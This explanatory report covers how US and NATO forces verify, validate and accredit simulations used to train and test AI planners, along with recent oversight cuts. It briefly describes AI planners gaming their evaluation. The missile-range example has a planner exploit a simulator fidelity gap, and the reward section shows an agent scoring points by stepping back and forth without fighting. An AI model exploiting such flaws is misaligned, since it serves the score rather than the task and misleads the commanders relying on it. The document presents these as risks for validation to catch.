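# Verification, validation and accreditation of military simulations used to test AI planners

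## Why AI planners are trained and tested in simulations

Verification, validation and accreditation (VV&A) is the process by which armed forces decide whether they can rely on a simulation for a particular job. The US Defense Department, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, and NATO each have their own version. For most of VV&A's history, the simulations were used by people, such as a pilot in training or an analyst comparing two missile designs. Developers now also use simulations for most of the training and testing of AI planners, which are AI systems that propose or choose military courses of action. They have also begun work on AI strategists, which plan a whole campaign or war.

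A model is a physical, mathematical or logical representation of a system, entity or process, such as an equation for how far a missile flies. A simulation is a method for running a model over time. A simulator is the software that does this, such as a program that moves a missile and its target second by second until the missile hits or misses.

### Verification, validation and accreditation

Verification means checking that a simulation matches its developer's description and specifications. Validation means determining how accurately it represents the real world for an intended use. Accreditation is the official certification that the simulation is acceptable for a specific purpose.

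Suppose a developer writes a model of an air-launched missile, and the specification lists a range of 40 kilometres at any launch height. A verifier reads the code, runs it and gets 40 kilometres every time. This check would have caught a programmer's confusion of kilometres with nautical miles. But the real missile flies 40 kilometres only when the aircraft launches it high up, where the air is thin. Near the ground it flies 15. The code matches the specification, so this error will show up only in validation, when someone compares the model's output with measurements from real firings. The accrediting official then decides whether the model is suitable for a particular purpose, because the same model may be adequate for a study of high-altitude combat and useless for a study of low-flying aircraft.

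An analyst working on high-altitude combat might use this model for years without simulating a low launch. An AI planner that tries thousands of plans will soon try one. It will find that, in the simulator, an aircraft hiding behind a ridge can hit targets 40 kilometres away. It will settle on that plan, which works only because of a fidelity gap, a difference between the simulator's behaviour and the real world's.

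### Types and levels of simulation

Military users classify simulations by how much of them is real. In a live simulation, real people operate real equipment and only the effects are simulated, as when soldiers' rifles send laser pulses to sensors on the other side's uniforms. In a virtual simulation, real people operate simulated equipment, as in a flight simulator. In a constructive simulation, the people are simulated too. A human may give the orders, but the software determines the results.

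The Army's National Training Center at Fort Irwin, California, has a mock village named Razish. Troops who attack it are taking part in a live simulation. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a constructive simulation of the same village, a prototype from the Army Cyber Institute that puts AI-controlled soldiers into a digital copy. AI planners train almost entirely in constructive simulations, because these need no human participants and can run faster than real time, as many times as the computer allows.

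Simulations also differ in how much of a war they cover.

| Level | What it represents | Example | A typical question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | One component and its physics | Xpatch, which computes how an aircraft's shape reflects radar | How large does this aircraft look to that radar? |
| Engagement | One or a few weapons against one or a few targets | ESAMS (Enhanced Surface-to-Air Missile Simulation) | How likely is the missile to hit? |
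| Mission | Many aircraft, ships or launchers engaged in one task | AFSIM (Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling) | Does the strike force get through the air defences? |
| Campaign | A whole theatre over weeks or months | STORM (Synthetic Theater Operations Research Model) | What has each side lost after thirty days? |

Analysts often feed the results of detailed models into broader ones. An engagement model takes a radar reflection from an engineering model and calculates the probability of a hit. A mission simulator may then look up that probability in a table instead of simulating the missile's flight again, and a campaign model may reduce an entire air battle to a few loss rates. A mistake about one missile can therefore affect a forecast about a war, several steps from anything a tester could measure.

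### How a planner uses a simulator

One method is reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Corbett sets out the standard form. At each step the AI system, or agent, observes a state *s* (say, where everyone is), picks an action *a* (move, fire), receives a reward *r*, and passes to a new state *s′* with probability P(*s′* | *s*, *a*). Training looks for a policy, meaning a rule for picking actions, that makes the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

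r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. In training, the simulator determines the transition probabilities P, whereas in a war the real world would. Everything the agent learns about firing a weapon or crossing a street comes through P, so if the simulator gives the missile a range of 40 kilometres at every height, the policy will rely on that range at every height.

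People choose the reward, and their choice can make poor tactics score well. In Corbett's scenario, which has two squads of about ten soldiers, the agent's task is to destroy the enemy squad. Each enemy death earns 0.45 points and each friendly death subtracts 0.50. The agent earns 5 more points for wiping out the enemy squad and loses 5 if its own squad is wiped out. A decision that brings the agent closer to the enemy earns 0.002, and one that takes it farther away subtracts 0.0008. An attack that kills all ten enemies and loses nine friendly soldiers would therefore earn about 5 points, while standing still earns nothing. An agent could also gain 0.0012 points each time it stepped forward and back, without ever fighting. No squad leader would think much of either plan. *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020), a RAND study that combined reinforcement learning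 with AFSIM, warns that reward functions can change an AI's behaviour drastically and in unexpected ways. The study's agents did learn to cooperate in much simplified attacks on air defences, where strike aircraft learned to exploit the effects of jammers and decoys on a missile site.

A planner can also search without learning. A program generates many candidate plans, runs each through the simulator, keeps the highest-scoring ones, alters them slightly and repeats the process. Classical planning algorithms work more deductively. They chain together actions whose requirements and effects people have written down in advance, and they use those written effects in place of a simulator. Commercial products combine these methods. *Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype* (2026) reports an agreement worth up to $7.5 million to prototype a campaign planner, Omega, with US Special Operations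 Command. Smack Technologies says Omega combines classical planning with deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with neural networks).

In a newer approach, a language model writes the plan and a simulator scores it. *IFPV*, a system from Zhengzhou University in China (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), divides the writing among several language-model agents, which explore routes, assess the situation and coordinate the units. The finished plan then runs in a simulator named ACTS, which models movement, weapon ranges, chance hits and damage. A simulated opponent predicts where the most important units are heading and acts against them. After several runs, the system reports how often the plan succeeded, its operational cost and how far the units strayed from their intended paths. Compared with a language model that writes its plan in one step, IFPV raised mission success by 19.4%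 and cut operational cost by 41.7%. Both figures were measured in ACTS and don't show how either planner would perform outside it. Huang and colleagues call the scoring step "plan verification", but it doesn't verify the simulator, and a plan can succeed in every run even if nobody has compared the simulator with the real world.

### Training ground, examination and live aid

A simulator can train a planner, score it, or forecast the result of a plan in an operation that is about to start or already under way. The same software can do all three, but an error does different damage in each use.

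Simulations used for training have to run fast, so they leave out detail. Corbett assumes that a small unit can wait no more than six hours for a result and must get it from a computer costing $4,000 to $5,000. The prototype therefore moves soldiers in preset formations and omits drones, artillery, reconnaissance and weather. Zhang and colleagues recommended tuning simulations to balance speed against accuracy for much the same reason. The agent doesn't learn to avoid or use anything the simulation leaves out, and this gap remains after training ends.

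When a simulation is used to test a planner, an error in the simulation produces a false score. Huang and colleagues complain that simulated enemies often follow fixed scripts, so plans are tested against an enemy that doesn't adapt. Their predictive opponent raised the average suppression rate, a measure of how far the enemy hampers the plan, by 31.8% over a rule-based one. This makes the test harder, but not necessarily more accurate. Planners can also be tested against people. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes a Marine Corps event, scheduled for 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, in which service members play against an AI from the company Strategy Robot. They will use the software Command Professional Edition, in scenarios involving drone swarms and carrier strike groups. The Marine Corps presents the tournament as a step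 towards giving human players a skilled adversary, but the scores will also be evidence about the AI, or at least about its skill at Command. Matlin (2026) is broadly right to argue, in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, that open-ended wargames using language models can expose an AI's failures, but that a good performance in them does not amount to a safety case, which is a documented, auditable argument that a system is safe for a given use.

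A simulator used as a live aid has to model the current enemy and terrain. Corbett's design has two modes. One plays back a plan that the leader has already made, and in early trials a simulated squad followed the route drawn on the leader's map. The other generates plans against an enemy whose position and intentions are partly guesswork, so its output should be a range of outcomes. According to Corbett, the Army's command systems have no effective way to display such a range. A commander may act on the forecast within hours, which leaves little time to check whether the simulator was validated for similar conditions. Accreditation applies to a specific purpose, so accreditation for training does not cover use as a live aid.

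### Why there is little else to learn from

AI planners are trained and tested in simulations partly because there are too few real battles to use instead. Zhang and colleagues noted that air forces have flown very few missions against air defences by the standards of machine learning, and that virtually all of those missions succeeded. A system that learned from this record would see almost no failures. To compare two plans, a planner also needs to rerun a war with one decision changed, which is impossible with a real war.

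Large exercises provide only some of the data that AI planners need. They take months to arrange, tie up units that have other work, and yield one run each. Safety rules forbid firing live missiles at crewed aircraft. Heavy jamming would disrupt civilian radio and show foreign listeners what the equipment can do, so commanders hold much of it back. A reinforcement learning agent that needs many thousands of battles could not get them from exercises on any budget.

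There is even less evidence about the war that American planners worry about most, one with China. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports a discussion on 30 November 2026 between Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force department's studies and analysis, and the retired general David Deptula. Deptula pointed out that China has fought no major regional conflict recently that the United States could have observed. Niewood said that the service plans to use the same AI tools to explore courses of action for both its own side and the enemy's. He also suggested building AI "personas" of commanders and operators, since the service does not really know how to include the fog of war in its games. A year earlier, the Air Force had asked industry for games in which AI agents represent every entity and can play one another, play humans or join human teams. The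 article describes plans, not working systems. The personas would also need to be validated, because a persona of a Chinese commander is itself a model. The shortage of observations makes such a persona attractive, but also makes it hard to check.

### Demand in 2026

The Defense Department was already buying such tools in March 2025, when Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia* (2025) reported a contract with Scale AI for Thunderforge, a prototype that combines language models with simulations and wargames for planning military campaigns. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary signed a memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), that set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects", two of which directly concern AI planners.

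Agent Network is meant to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning campaigns to executing a "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Officials intend to embed the agents in command systems such as the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI platform for command and targeting, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), testimony to Congress by the Pentagon's AI chief, names US Indo-Pacific Command as a co-leader of the project. *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) reported its launch in June.

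Ender's Foundry, the strategy's simulation project, is meant to speed up AI-enabled simulation and tighten the feedback between simulation, development and operations. In May, Stanley described it as an advanced simulation environment, informed by data from live exercises, for developing new tactics and improving how humans and machines work together. The work runs through the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the department's research agency. According to DARPA's *DISCORD* page, the DISCORD programme implements Ender's Foundry and aims to build a "tactics engine" that combines live sensor data with detailed simulation and offers commanders a varied set of strategies instead of a single best one. The same system would then be used both for training and to help commanders during live operations.

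It is hard to tell how much of this exists. The strategy called for a first demonstration of every project within six months, by 9 July 2026. DARPA published its call for DISCORD proposals on 15 May and closed it on 9 July, the day the demonstration was due. According to its notice to bidders, DARPA expects to use several contractors and run two twelve-month phases, so the full programme is unlikely to finish before the second half of 2028. No award or delivered tool appears to have been made public by early December 2026. The project has also become harder to follow. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that the AI office, renamed the Super Intelligence Office, has removed basic details of its current priorities from its website.

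The same strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the possible "blockers" to fielding such systems rapidly, and says "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

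## How the Pentagon accredits a simulation

The Defense Department accredits simulations through a written procedure, parts of which the Barrier Removal Board may be able to waive. In a hypothetical case, an Air Force planning staff wants a simulator to compare three plans for the first ten days of an air campaign. The Air Force already owns a suitable one, which its analysts use to study new aircraft. The staff could run it tomorrow, but nobody has certified it for comparing campaign plans.

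DoD Instruction 5000.61, *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation*, covers every model or simulation that supports the Department of Defense's processes, products or decisions. It took effect on 17 September 2024 and replaced a 2009 version. Whoever develops or modifies a simulation must verify and validate it throughout its life, and whoever uses it must obtain accreditation for a specific intended use. A simulator with a good record in aircraft studies therefore still needs accreditation for testing AI planners.

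### The intended-use statement

A specific intended use is a detailed written statement of the class of problems the user wants to address, how the user will apply the simulation, and what kinds of output the user will rely on. For the air-campaign simulator, the three parts might read as follows.

1. The staff will rank three plans for the first ten days of an air campaign against an opponent with modern ground-based air defences. The ranking will help the commander choose which plan to develop further. The staff will not use the simulator to forecast who would win the war or to decide how many aircraft to buy.
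2. The simulator will run without human players. It will run each plan 500 times from the same starting forces, with chance deciding detections and hits. The staff will then repeat the runs with longer and shorter ranges for the enemy's missiles, because intelligence about those ranges is uncertain.
3. The staff will compare two statistics, aircraft lost per 1,000 sorties and the share of assigned targets destroyed, and will report how widely each varies between runs. Officers may watch the simulator's animated map to follow what happened, but may not cite it as evidence for a plan.

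A looser statement, such as "support to air-campaign planning", would leave validators unable to tell which conditions to check. It would also let a later user apply the accreditation to something nobody had examined, such as a low-level drone attack. The detail also matters for AI planners, because if the staff replaced its three plans with thousands from an AI planner, the second part of the detailed statement would no longer describe what the staff was doing.

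### Acceptability criteria

The next task is to decide how accurate the simulator has to be. An obvious test would be whether it predicts the outcome of a mission correctly, but the Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) advises against relying on that. Overall mission success and the ratio of surviving forces carry a great deal of uncertainty, and testers can seldom estimate them from live tests. The guidebook recommends narrower measures that strongly affect success, such as the range at which an enemy radar detects an aircraft or the number of successful engagements out of the total. Two criteria for the air-campaign simulator might be:

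1. At every combination of altitude and jamming that appears in the three plans, the simulator's average radar detection range must fall within 10% of the average that testers measure in flights against radars imitating the enemy's.
2. For each type of air-to-air missile in the plans, the simulated share of shots that hit must fall within 15 percentage points of the share in live firings at target drones.

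Both margins should depend on how large an error would change the decision. If adding 15 points to a missile's hit rate moves the second plan ahead of the first, a 15-point margin is too wide for this use. When a missile hits about half the time, testers need about 43 firings to estimate its hit rate to within 15 points at the usual 95% confidence, and about 385 to get within 5 points. Few air forces would fire 385 missiles for this. If the wide margin isn't good enough and the narrow one is unaffordable, the staff has to find other evidence or limit what it uses the simulator for.

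The simulator could also meet both criteria and still rank the plans wrongly. For example, the simulated enemy might move its missile launchers once a day, while the real one would move them every hour. A plan that relies on striking the launchers where reconnaissance last saw them would then look far better than it is. Measurable criteria cover only part of what determines the ranking, so the accrediting official has to rely on expert judgement or other models for the rest.

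### Plans, tests and reports

Officials record the process in four documents. The templates are in Military Standard 3022, the Department of Defense's *Documentation of Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Models and Simulations* (2008). The current version dates from April 2012.

| Document | What it contains | In the air-campaign case |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation plan | The acceptability criteria, the method for judging the simulation against them, the resources needed and any expected problems | The two criteria, the experts who will assess the results and the time they need |
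| Verification and validation (V&V) plan | The method for fitting the checks to the intended use and criteria, the list of tasks, the resources needed and any expected problems | Checks of the code, flights against test radars and 43 firings of each missile |
| V&V report | The results, the simulation's assumptions, capabilities, limitations and risks, unresolved issues and lessons learned | Detection ranges agree to within 8%, except under heavy jamming, where they differ by 20% |
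| Accreditation report | The assessment and its results, the name of the accrediting authority and the decision | Approval for comparing plans that don't depend on heavy jamming |

The accreditation plan has to be written before the V&V plan is final, because testers can't choose their tests until they know the accreditation criteria. The documents share much of their content, but different groups write them at different times. The guidebook therefore suggests that programmes produce the same information digitally, which may be faster, reduce errors and make the work easier for other users to pick up.

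The guidebook divides the work into nine steps, taken from a handbook by the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit organisation that analyses test data for the department. The team writes the intended-use statement, chooses which outputs to measure, lists the factors likely to affect them, sets the criteria and estimates how much data it needs. Then it repeatedly runs the model, compares it with tests and corrects it. For example, if the simulator's radars detect low-flying aircraft too early because its terrain data smooth out the hills, the developer installs finer terrain data and the team repeats the comparison with data from new flights. The flights must be new because the department doesn't accept validation against the same data that developers used to adjust a model. The team verifies the final version only after all the corrections, because each one changes the software.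 The last two steps are the formal comparison with real-world data and the judgement of whether the simulator is acceptable.

A working group coordinates the accreditation process. It should include the people who will use the results, the developer, the testers and the person who assesses the simulation for accreditation. The guidebook recommends that the group meet at least once a quarter and whenever something important changes, such as the intended use or the schedule.

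In the invented case, the accrediting official approves the simulator only for plans without heavy jamming. If the most promising of the three plans depends on heavy jamming, the approval doesn't cover it. The staff can pay for more tests, have the developer improve the simulator, or compare that plan with the others by another method.

### Records and effort

The instruction sets the minimum that officials must record, whether or not they use the standard templates. The record must identify who did the work and when, the intended use, the requirements and criteria, the activities, the sources and dates of the data, and the results with their limitations and risks. It must also name the exact version of the software and its data, so that if the developer changes a missile model a month after the decision, a later user can see that the approval applied to an earlier version. The record ends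 with the accreditation decision and the name of the authority who made it.

The amount of work required to produce that record varies. The instruction tells officials to balance the effort against the importance, risk and impact of using the results, and to tailor it to the intended use. This is sensible, since a simulator that illustrates a classroom lecture doesn't need to be checked against missile firings, while one used for a war plan might. But the instruction sets no thresholds, so for the same simulator and the same use, one headquarters could ask for a year of tests while another accepted the judgment of a panel of experts.

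### Who has authority

The accreditation authority and the validation authority needn't be the same body, and a campaign simulator usually has several validators. Each service has the final say on how shared models represent its own forces, so the Air Force would judge the bombers in the air-campaign simulator and the Navy would judge any carrier aircraft. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency is responsible for the terrain.

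The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) is the final validation authority for how simulations represent non-US forces and capabilities. An Air Force team that builds its own model of a foreign missile can't declare the model accurate by itself. The rule guards against teams modeling an enemy that suits their purposes, and it should stop two services from unknowingly using different versions of the same missile. It can't supply missing evidence, though, so the DIA may have the final say on a weapon it knows little about. The guidebook's example of uncertainty from lack of knowledge is a foreign weapon about which the department has little intelligence.

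The American side of the simulation gets less outside scrutiny. The service that develops, modifies or uses a simulation must provide the resources for VV&A. In the air-campaign case, the Air Force would pay for the checks, validate its own aircraft and accredit a simulator that its own staff wanted to use. This arrangement need not lead to a poor decision, but the official who signs the accreditation may work for the commander who is waiting for it.

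The guidebook also sets out the services' rules for reusing simulations. The Army lets a responsible official accredit a simulation for a whole class of applications, and a new application within the guidelines doesn't require full verification and validation again. In the Air Force, deputy chiefs of staff may accredit models that many users share. The Navy tells its organisations to reuse simulations as far as possible. These shortcuts don't apply to weapons testing, where each new intended use needs its own accreditation, although earlier records can let the team concentrate on what has changed.

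### When a simulation replaces a live test

Stricter rules apply when the department uses a simulation to judge a weapon it is buying. Operational testing checks whether ordinary military users can do their job with the weapon in realistic conditions. Live-fire testing examines how well it survives attack or how much damage it does. Simulation results may officially replace live data when testers can't stage the necessary event because they lack the enemy's equipment, the battle is too large or the test would be unsafe. The rules for this are in Department of Defense Manual 5000.102, *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation*, which took effect on 9 December 2024.

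The manual would apply if the Air Force used the simulator to decide whether a new jamming aircraft was effective in a campaign, but not if a staff only used it to compare plans. The accreditation authority would be the service's operational test agency, or a live-fire test organisation for live-fire questions. The programme manager, who is trying to deliver the aircraft, would set up the working group, find the money and schedule the live tests, but would not decide whether to accredit the simulator.

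The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) sits above the services. Congress created it in 1983 as an independent authority on weapons testing. For each programme on its oversight list, DOT&E approves the overall simulation strategy, reviews the V&V plans and does its own analysis of the results. A simulation's managers must send it their final V&V plan at least 30 days before the test, the required accreditation or the official runs. The manual also requires estimates of uncertainty and restricts extrapolation beyond tested conditions.

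Programmes on the oversight list must obtain accreditation before the "runs for record", whose results count in the official evaluation. The order matters because a team that has already seen its aircraft score well in the simulator will find it harder to insist on a criterion that the simulator fails. The Director can waive the requirement, and the manual does not list acceptable grounds for doing so.

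Campaign simulations often join several models, and the manual has rules for these "systems of systems". Suppose the Air Force connects its aircraft simulator to a Navy ship model and a model of the enemy's radar network. A bombed radar stays out of action in the aircraft simulator, but crews repair it in six hours in the network model. Each model may have passed its own accreditation, but together they could show aircraft flying safely past a radar that is working in the ship model. The working group must verify and validate the connections that carry data between the models, and confirm that differing assumptions don't produce inconsistent or incorrect results. It has to follow whole sequences of events, including the order in which operators and automatic systems act, instead of checking each model separately. The programme manager must also make agreements with the owners of outside models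 and keep track of versions, because a change in one office can invalidate a result in another.

### Evidence on compliance

It is hard to tell how well the department follows these rules, because there doesn't appear to be a public count of how many simulations in use have a current accreditation, or of how often DOT&E grants waivers. The available evidence is mostly criticism of policy. The guidebook cites a 2020 review by the research organisation MITRE, which found the department's guidance on verification methods too generic. In its annual report for fiscal 2025, DOT&E argued that spending on test facilities must include rigorous VV&A, but that doesn't show how often programmes skip it.

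The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the department's wider test policies in December 2025. GAO made 13 recommendations, including involving testers earlier and testing repeatedly with digital twins (detailed virtual copies of a system). The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. By 12 August 2026 it had addressed none of them, according to a letter from members of the armed services committees (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The members who wrote the letter oppose the department's policy, but the department could easily correct the count if it were wrong.

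The public now has less access to DOT&E's documents. Its annual reports described problems with individual weapons, and the letter says that all the unclassified ones were gone from its website by 31 July 2026. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has archived copies. On the official site, DOT&E's *T&E Oversight List* (2026) opens only with a government access card, so the public can't check there which programmes must obtain accreditation before their runs for record.

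### The 2025 cuts

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The office had 126 civilian posts at the time, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed weapons delivery, and that the cuts would save $300 million a year. The order came 20 days after DOT&E's acting director signed the new guidebook.

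GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) breaks the posts down by area. Air warfare, the area most relevant to an air-campaign simulator, had 14 civilian posts in May 2025, 4 in June and 6 in January 2026. Across all areas, there were 30 posts in June and 45 in January, which suggests that the office has regained some staff. These totals are uncertain because the breakdown accounts for only 89 of the original 126 posts.

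The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, or programmes in fields they didn't know, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. Breaking Defense lists electronic warfare among the gaps in expertise. In the invented case, a reviewer without that expertise might not see why the simulator's 20% error under heavy jamming mattered. The reorganisation also stopped work on IDA's support contract, which disrupted access to test data for about two months. Without those data, DOT&E staff could not easily compare a simulation with the tests behind it.

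The oversight list shrank as well, from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025. The department had cancelled or merged some of the programmes that disappeared, so the drop of 92 overstates the loss of scrutiny. But a continuing programme that leaves the list is no longer subject to DOT&E's review of its V&V plans or the specific rule about accreditation before runs for record. According to the letter from members of Congress, the list included only 15 of roughly 110 efforts in the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast route for prototypes and early fielding. DOT&E staff told GAO they feared the services could use this route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests.

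GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes. The operational test agencies, which hold the authority to accredit, still exist. GAO's evidence on risk comes largely from interviews with staff whose office had just lost most of its posts, and nobody has yet publicly identified a simulation that was approved because there was no reviewer to catch an error. The Pentagon says the cuts save money, while critics expect costly mistakes (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). It will take longer to find out who is right because the reports are offline.

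### The Barrier Removal Board and the argument over speed

The cuts left the written rules in place, but the Barrier Removal Board could set some of them aside. The January 2026 strategy made the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, whose office also issues Instruction 5000.61, responsible for creating the board. That instruction is based on a department directive, so the board could probably waive the general requirement for accreditation. Its power over operational testing is less clear. DOT&E's oversight role comes from statute, but the rule that a listed programme must obtain accreditation before its runs for record comes from a manual, under which only the Director can grant waivers. The strategy doesn't cover disagreements between the board and the Director. No waiver of a simulation's accreditation appears to be public.

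The Department of War defends the approach by describing military AI as a race that the fastest learner will win. It wants to deploy new commercial AI models within 30 days of their release. If accrediting a simulation takes a year, its users may be several models behind by the time it is approved. The urgency is real because commanders already use AI in combat. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through the Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. They also think the department should have removed many of its non-statutory barriers to AI long ago.

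Parts of the strategy could improve validation by making it easier for a team checking a simulator to get test and combat data from another service. The strategy orders the services to publish catalogues of their data and gives officials seven days to justify refusing a request from the department's AI office. GAO's recommendations on iterative testing are also meant to find problems sooner. Much of the delay in accreditation probably comes from repeated paperwork, unavailable data and late planning, and officials can reduce all three without skipping the comparison with live tests.

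Kane and Chaudhry object that the department removed barriers without building the capacity to evaluate what it deploys. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 made assurance, meaning work to ensure that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars, but named no office to do the work and directed no money to it. In May the department had increased the number of AI companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or facilities. According to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, GAO found that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Kane and Chaudhry also report that the department missed the strategy's July deadline for demonstrations, so test and certification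 rules were probably not the only obstacle.

The case for speed also depends on users finding errors quickly. The strategy is to put AI into operators' hands, gather feedback within days and push out updates. This can work for a tool that summarises reports, because a reader can compare the summary with the original the same day. An officer can't check a plan for a ten-day air campaign this way, so if the plan exploits an error in the simulator, the error may not be discovered until the plan is used in combat.

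## How NATO and its members judge a simulation

There may be no formal accreditation process outside the United States, as NATO (2018) notes in its profile of modelling and simulation standards. A planning staff in another NATO country that wants a simulator for the same kind of comparison may therefore have no official to accredit it. Other countries may speak of "acceptance", the decision to use a simulation for a specific purpose. A commander can accept a simulation that nobody has officially certified.

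The main method written to support that decision is the Generic Methodology for Verification and Validation (GM-VV). It came out of the modelling and simulation groups in NATO's Science and Technology Organization, which coordinates defence research among the allies. One of these groups, MSG-054, dealt with an "overlay" for federations, which are several simulators joined over a network to run as one. The overlay added verification, validation and accreditation tasks to each step of an existing process for building federations. By 2018 that process had been retired, but NATO still listed the overlay pending a successor.

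A later group, MSG-073, worked on a method that didn't depend on any one way of building software. It drew on REVVA, an earlier European project. The Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization (SISO) published the method in an introduction (2012), an implementation guide (2013) and a reference manual.

### From purpose to recommendation

The sponsor, who needs the simulation, first tells the GM-VV team which decision it will inform and what the consequences of a wrong answer would be. The team turns this into an acceptance goal, such as determining whether a simulator ranks two supply plans correctly. Such a goal is too broad to test directly, so the team divides it into smaller goals until each is narrow enough to measure, then writes acceptability criteria for those smaller goals.

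The criteria concern the simulation's correctness, validity and utility. Verification checks correctness, and validation checks validity. A simulation has utility if it helps its users, for instance by producing the figure they need before they have to decide. The team also sets standards for its own work, including how independent the people gathering evidence must be from the developer.

Next the team plans and carries out the tests and reviews that will supply evidence. Each result supports or defeats a claim that the simulation meets a criterion, and those claims together support or defeat the broader claim above them. GM-VV calls the whole structure a goal-claim network. The practice of breaking goals down into criteria comes from requirements engineering, in which designers turn a customer's wishes into a list of things a product must do. Building claims up from evidence comes from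 safety engineering, in which the operator of a railway or reactor has to argue from evidence that its equipment is safe.

Finally, the team delivers an acceptance recommendation and the argument for it. The team can recommend accepting the simulation, rejecting it, or accepting it under conditions, and the sponsor then decides.

The American documents also require criteria, evidence and a record of limitations, but GM-VV puts more weight on the reasoning that connects them. If simulated trucks were 3% too fast, for example, a GM-VV argument has to include the reason that error doesn't matter for the decision at hand, which a test report can leave out.

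### An argument about two supply plans

Suppose a NATO brigade needs supplies for ten days. At present, 100 trucks, each carrying 10 tonnes, make a round trip from a port to the brigade every two days, which delivers 5,000 tonnes in ten days. The staff is considering a railway plan in which trains would take the cargo to a new depot near the front and 70 of the trucks would carry it the rest of the way, making one round trip a day. The depot takes two days to open, so the trucks would work for eight days and deliver 5,600 tonnes. The simulator therefore ranks the railway plan first.

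The staff has months of records for the road plan, so the team treats that plan's figure of 5,000 tonnes as reliable and concentrates on the railway plan. The team's top claim is that the simulator correctly ranks the two plans by tonnes delivered in ten days, and six smaller claims support it.

| Claim | Acceptability criterion | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Total tonnage is the right measure | Both plans carry the same mix of fuel, ammunition and food | The two cargo lists, which match |
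| The software keeps track of cargo | In every run, tonnes loaded equal tonnes delivered, destroyed or still on the way | An automatic check of 1,000 runs, with no discrepancy |
| The simulated depot opens at a realistic time | Within 10 hours of the real time | Three exercises, in which depots opened 4, 6 and 9 hours later than simulated |
| Simulated trucks travel at a realistic speed | Average round trip within 5% of the real one | 40 convoys on similar roads, which took 3% longer than simulated |
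| Errors this small can't reverse the ranking | The railway plan stays ahead with both errors at their limits | A calculation |
| Simulated attacks on the railway are realistic | Days without trains match the record of comparable attacks | The opinion of two officers |

The fifth claim connects the measurements to the ranking. Suppose the team had allowed errors of 20 hours in the depot's opening time and 10% in the round-trip time. If the depot opened 20 hours late, the railway plan would deliver about 5,020 tonnes, still slightly more than the road plan. If round trips took 10% longer, it would deliver about 5,090. But if both happened, it would deliver only about 4,560 tonnes, well below the road plan. With the tighter margins in the table, the railway plan stays ahead by about 56 tonnes even in the worst combination.

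The sixth claim fails because it rests on two officers' opinions rather than a record of attacks. It is also the most important claim, because if the depot holds no reserve, one day without trains loses 700 tonnes and puts the road plan ahead. The other five claims do not justify using the simulator when the sponsor expects attacks. The team therefore recommends accepting it for this comparison only if the railway is safe from attack.

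The evidence also covers only the two plans the staff wrote, so it would not apply if an AI planner sent convoys down forest tracks where nobody had timed a truck.

### How a structured argument can fail

A neat argument can be wrong, as a military case from safety engineering shows. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the aircraft's safety case, drawn up only a few years earlier, had missed the serious dangers in the aircraft's design. The people who prepared the safety case had generally assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway.

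A team validating a simulator can make the same mistake, especially if its sponsor has already paid for the software. It may collect evidence for the claims it expects to prove and leave out a branch that would cause trouble. If the team in the supply example had never thought of attacks on the railway, every claim in its argument would have passed. Drawing the argument as a one-page tree helps because an outsider would probably notice a missing branch sooner there than in several hundred pages of test reports. The outsider still needs to be given time and access to review it.

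### Guidance and obligation

GM-VV is a guide that NATO doesn't require anyone to follow. NATO's standards profile is a recommendation, and a standard listed in it becomes mandatory only if a separate standardisation agreement supports it. In 2018 the profile listed four entries for verification and validation: GM-VV, the federation overlay and two American documents (a guide to recommended practice and a set of templates). NATO included American material because other countries also use it. Many members have national standards, and the profile described GM-VV as a first step in addressing the lack of internationally recognised ones.

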